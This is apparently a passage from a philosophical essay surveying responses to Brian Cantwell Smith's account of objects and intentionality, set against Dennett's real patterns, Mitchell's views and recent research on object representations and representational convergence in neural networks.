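Smith concluded that the notion of computing is too murky to serve as a basic category. He wanted a framework covering all active, physically embodied systems whose states are about something. It would include everything learned about computers, but no part of it would coincide with present-day computer science.

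This goes well beyond the point about ordinary software, which left intact the belief that thinking is computation. If the later book is right, neither that belief nor its denial has very definite content. The question for both schools would then be how any physical system, brain or machine, comes to have states that are about things, and a theory of that has to include an account of the things those states are about.

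## Responses to Smith's claim about objects

Few published responses address the essay itself. Philosophers and AI researchers have mostly responded to its claim about objects as Smith presents it in his 1996 and 2019 books.

### How much Smith has to assume

Toribio sympathised with the aim of the 1996 book. Most theories of how thoughts come to be about things start with a thinker and a thing that are already distinct, and she agreed with Smith that a good theory should explain how they became distinct, but she doubted that he had done so. Smith treats his "s-region" and "o-region" as temporary devices, but Toribio thought they brought back the split between subject and object under new names, and that even the last chapter did not clearly remove it.

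Smith can reply that his principle of irreduction allows assumptions, provided people account for the ones they use. Toribio accepted that Smith tries to do this for the two regions. She concluded that some key parts of his account of knowledge might survive even if his metaphysical ambitions were somewhat overblown.

Toribio also compared Smith's picture to dynamical systems theory, which describes how a system's state changes over time. A pendulum with friction eventually hangs still, a state called an attractor. Smith's objects similarly settle out of the interaction between the two regions. But to describe the pendulum as settling, someone must first choose to measure its angle and speed. Toribio argued that Smith likewise has to fix some dimensions before any object can emerge, and that his own position rules this out.

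Hinton's family-tree network suggests part of an answer. Training determined what its six hidden units stood for, so a designer can fix the number of dimensions without fixing their meaning. But Hinton still chose the inputs, and every system needs some. Smith could reply that animals' inputs came from evolution, not from a theorist. He would then need to explain how evolution produced them, and the book contains very little about mechanisms. Toribio was unsure whether it contained a theory or only a list of conditions for one, and Keer had much the same doubt about the 2019 book.

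### Dennett and real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed Smith's work in "Brian Cantwell Smith on evolution, objectivity, and intentionality", and Smith wrote a reply. The paper appeared in *Philosophy of Mental Representation* (2002), edited by Hugh Clapin, for which five philosophers each wrote about another's views, the subject replied, and then all five discussed the exchange.

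Dennett's 1991 article "Real Patterns" had set out a rival view of what makes something real. His main example was the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. Each square's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. The rules apply only to individual squares, but one arrangement of five "on" squares, the glider, reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Anyone who knows this can predict that an undisturbed glider will have moved 100 squares diagonally after 400 steps, without calculating the states of individual squares.

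For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every square, whether or not anyone has noticed it. He and Smith agree on much. The rules of Life don't mention gliders, just as Smith thought physical law doesn't mark off tables as objects. Dennett also allowed that two observers could follow different patterns in the same data and both be right. But Dennett's gliders don't need a subject to stabilise them, and he has a test for telling real patterns from imaginary ones, which Smith lacks.

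Smith could object that the Game of Life has a predefined grid of squares, so everyone agrees on the list that a shorter description is compared with, while the world has no such list. This is a fair point about the example, but it doesn't refute Dennett's view. Smith himself thought that physical law governs fields and positions, so a follower of Dennett could compare the shorter description with one in those terms.

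### Reviews of the 2019 book

The London Review of Books essay set Smith's book beside *Rebooting AI*, in which Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis defend symbolic reasoning. They argue that a machine can't understand the word "car" just from the words that tend to occur near it, because it also has to know something about cars. They accept that everyday concepts are ill-defined but still want programs to reason about them with symbols, though they admit they can't explain how. Since the review appeared, language models have become very good at ordinary prose without a hand-built store of symbols, which weakens this argument.

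The same essay's discussion of causal reasoning makes a better case for starting from objects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws diagrams in which arrows join causes to effects. To work out how many smokers died of lung cancer because they smoked, a researcher has to estimate how many would have died if they had not smoked. That requires a settled view of who counts as a smoker. The same question about obesity is harder because people can avoid obesity in many ways, and exercising more may extend life by a different amount than changing diet.

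Smith claimed that someone has to produce well-defined concepts, and he never denied that people need them for some purposes. The contrast between smoking and obesity supports his claim, because the calculation works best where people have already done most of the work of producing those concepts. The reviewer observed that Pearl's diagrams belong to the world of objects and properties that humans create, and do not connect that world to raw data.

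Smith wanted an intelligent system to defer to the world when its representations turn out to be wrong. Elliott Hauser, of the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that AI systems now create parts of the social world, such as credit scores, so deferring to the world increasingly means deferring to algorithms.

Suppose two people are equally able to repay a loan, but a program gives one of them a low score. The lender charges that person 25 per cent interest instead of 8, and the person defaults because of the higher payments. The score now looks accurate. Smith can say that the score is as real as any other institutional object but still wrong, because it was supposed to measure the borrower's ability to repay before the lender set the rate. But checking the score against the default would not reveal the mistake. Someone would have to ask whether the person would have repaid at 8 per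 cent, so deference to the world has to include reasoning about cases that never occurred.

Maya Krishnan's 2020 review of the book in the Oxonian Review placed Smith in the tradition of Hubert Dreyfus and John Haugeland, who used Martin Heidegger's philosophy to interpret computing. Tim Crane's review in the Times Literary Supplement took its title from Haugeland's complaint that computers "don't give a damn". Krishnan noted that Smith added ethical content with no obvious origin in Heidegger. This content may still be right, but it needs its own defence, which Smith's account of objects does not supply. A person could agree that objects result from registration without accepting that registration requires ethical commitment.

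### Mitchell on a world made of text

In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, written for a symposium in his honour, Melanie Mitchell accepts Smith's central point that dividing the world into objects is something intelligence achieves. She had known him for more than thirty years. She found his 1996 book "a bit impenetrable" and began to understand the argument properly only when she read his 2019 book.

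Mitchell illustrates the issue with a story from her former doctoral adviser, Douglas Hofstadter. He once heard Herbert Simon say that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time needed to recognise your mother. Simon's remark fits the view that perception supplies objects and that the interesting part of cognition starts afterwards. Hofstadter thought that everything of interest happened within those 100 milliseconds. Mitchell puts Smith on Hofstadter's side, though Smith also wanted a system to be committed to the world it perceives.

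Mitchell argues that language models receive the world "on a silver platter" because human writing already divides it into objects and events. Someone who writes "the cup fell off the table" has separated the cup from the table and picked out the fall as one event, so a model that learns to predict the sentence never has to do this itself.

Changde Du and colleagues (2025) tested what such models do with the objects they receive, in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They repeatedly gave a language model, and another model that also handles pictures, three of 1,854 everyday objects and asked which was the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers they worked out 66 dimensions along which the models seemed to compare the objects. People could interpret many of these dimensions, such as whether something is an animal or a food.

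Nobody gave the models a list of 66 dimensions, but the researchers chose the 1,854 objects. The study therefore leaves the same gap as Hinton's family trees, where the 24 people were also given in advance. It is good evidence that networks can find ways to sort objects, which Mitchell and Smith can both accept. Testing whether a network can find the objects themselves would require a system that starts without names for them.

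### Finding objects in pictures

Yihao Li and colleagues (2025) studied such systems in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* A vision transformer is a network that divides a picture into small square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether those numbers indicate which patches belong to the same object. Appearance alone is not enough to tell, because in a picture of two red cars, a door on one car looks much like a door on the other but belongs with its own car's wheels, which look quite different.

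The researchers trained a probe, a small separate program, to predict whether two image patches came from the same object, using the network's numbers for each patch. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time. This information was clearly present in networks that had learned without category labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of pictures. It was much weaker in networks trained to sort photographs into categories chosen by people. When the researchers removed the information, the networks did worse at other tasks, so the networks had been using it.

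These networks are a stronger objection to the essay than Hinton's network, because nobody specified how many objects a picture contained and the networks did some of the dividing themselves. The claim that people who build networks always start from a fixed set of objects is therefore false of at least some networks today, though it may have been true of most in 1997.

The probe's result is less of a problem for Smith's view of the world. People took the photographs, usually with some object in mind, and people drew the outlines used to train the probe. A probe trained on human outlines can show only whether the network has the information needed to recover them. The same numbers might also support a division that treats a car and its shadow as one thing, or each wheel as a separate one. Taking the result as proof that the world consists of cars and wheels would be an inscription error.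 According to Hauser, Smith had a related doubt about "explainable AI", the attempt to produce reasons for networks' outputs. He thought such explanations would force the networks' detail back into the few concepts that had caused the trouble.

A better test would train probes on several rival ways of dividing the same scenes. It would count against Smith if networks with very different tasks all relied on one division and had not learned it from pictures people had selected. A division that changed with the task would support him, just as a cartographer and a sailor count different numbers of islands in Georgian Bay. The weaker result for networks trained on labels is weak evidence that the task matters.

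### Whether networks converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared representation of reality. The convergence they propose is close to the result that would count against Smith's claim about objects.

As evidence, Huh and colleagues compared how vision networks and language models represented about a thousand pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours, the pictures that a vision network represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many of the ten neighbouring pictures had their captions on the second list. Better language models tended to agree more with vision networks. The highest scores were about 0.16, meaning that between one and two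 of the ten neighbours matched on average. This is well above the 0.01 expected by chance, but most of the neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 should count as strong alignment.

They also offered a mathematical reason to expect convergence. They imagined a world of discrete events, with pictures and sentences as different records of the same events. If each record preserves all the information about its event, then networks that learn which records tend to occur together should arrive at the same measure of similarity, whichever kind of record they are trained on. The researchers presented this world as an idealisation. Their argument can't be evidence that the real world consists of discrete events, because it assumes them.

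Later tests have given mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) translated one text model's representations into another's without using any matched examples. The translations scored up to 0.92 for similarity to the real representations, where 1 means pointing in exactly the same direction. However, all the models had learned from human writing, and on Mitchell's view that writing reflects how people had already divided up the world.

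Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that some measures of convergence give larger networks higher scores just for being larger. When they corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, most of the apparent convergence in the networks' overall arrangement of items disappeared, but agreement in which items are close neighbours remained. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Sophia Koepke and colleagues (2026) reported that even this agreement drops substantially when the comparison includes millions of items instead of about a thousand, and that what remains is mostly coarse. For example, a vision network and a language model may both place beaches near other beaches but differ in which beaches they place closest together.

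Smith's view is compatible with coarse agreement between systems. He held that people can stabilise some parts of the world and not others, so different systems should often settle on similar divisions. Shared human habits in taking and describing pictures would also push the networks towards similar divisions. He would find it much harder to explain detailed agreement among systems that had different sensors and goals and did not use human-selected data.

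### Predictions about AI

In 2019 Smith also predicted that neither deep learning nor any approach then proposed to succeed it would lead to genuine intelligence. Mitchell thinks that AI still cannot reliably deal with what lies outside its training, and that no one has begun to work out how to build judgment. Both views could be wrong even if Smith is right that the world has no ready-made objects, because a machine might still learn to register what it finds, as people do. Machines might also fail for some other reason even if the world were neatly divided into objects.

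Because of the same gap, a success for AI need not count against Smith's view of the world. Mitchell counts AI's gold medals in mathematics competitions as successes of reckoning. The people who set a competition problem define everything in it exactly, so a contestant never has to decide what counts as one triangle, the way hospital staff must decide what counts as one patient. Choosing what to define is a large part of research mathematics and is closer to what interested Smith. But once mathematicians agree on a definition, what follows from it does not depend on further judgment about where one thing ends and another begins. Success in mathematics is therefore little evidence about whether the rest of the world comes divided up in the same way.
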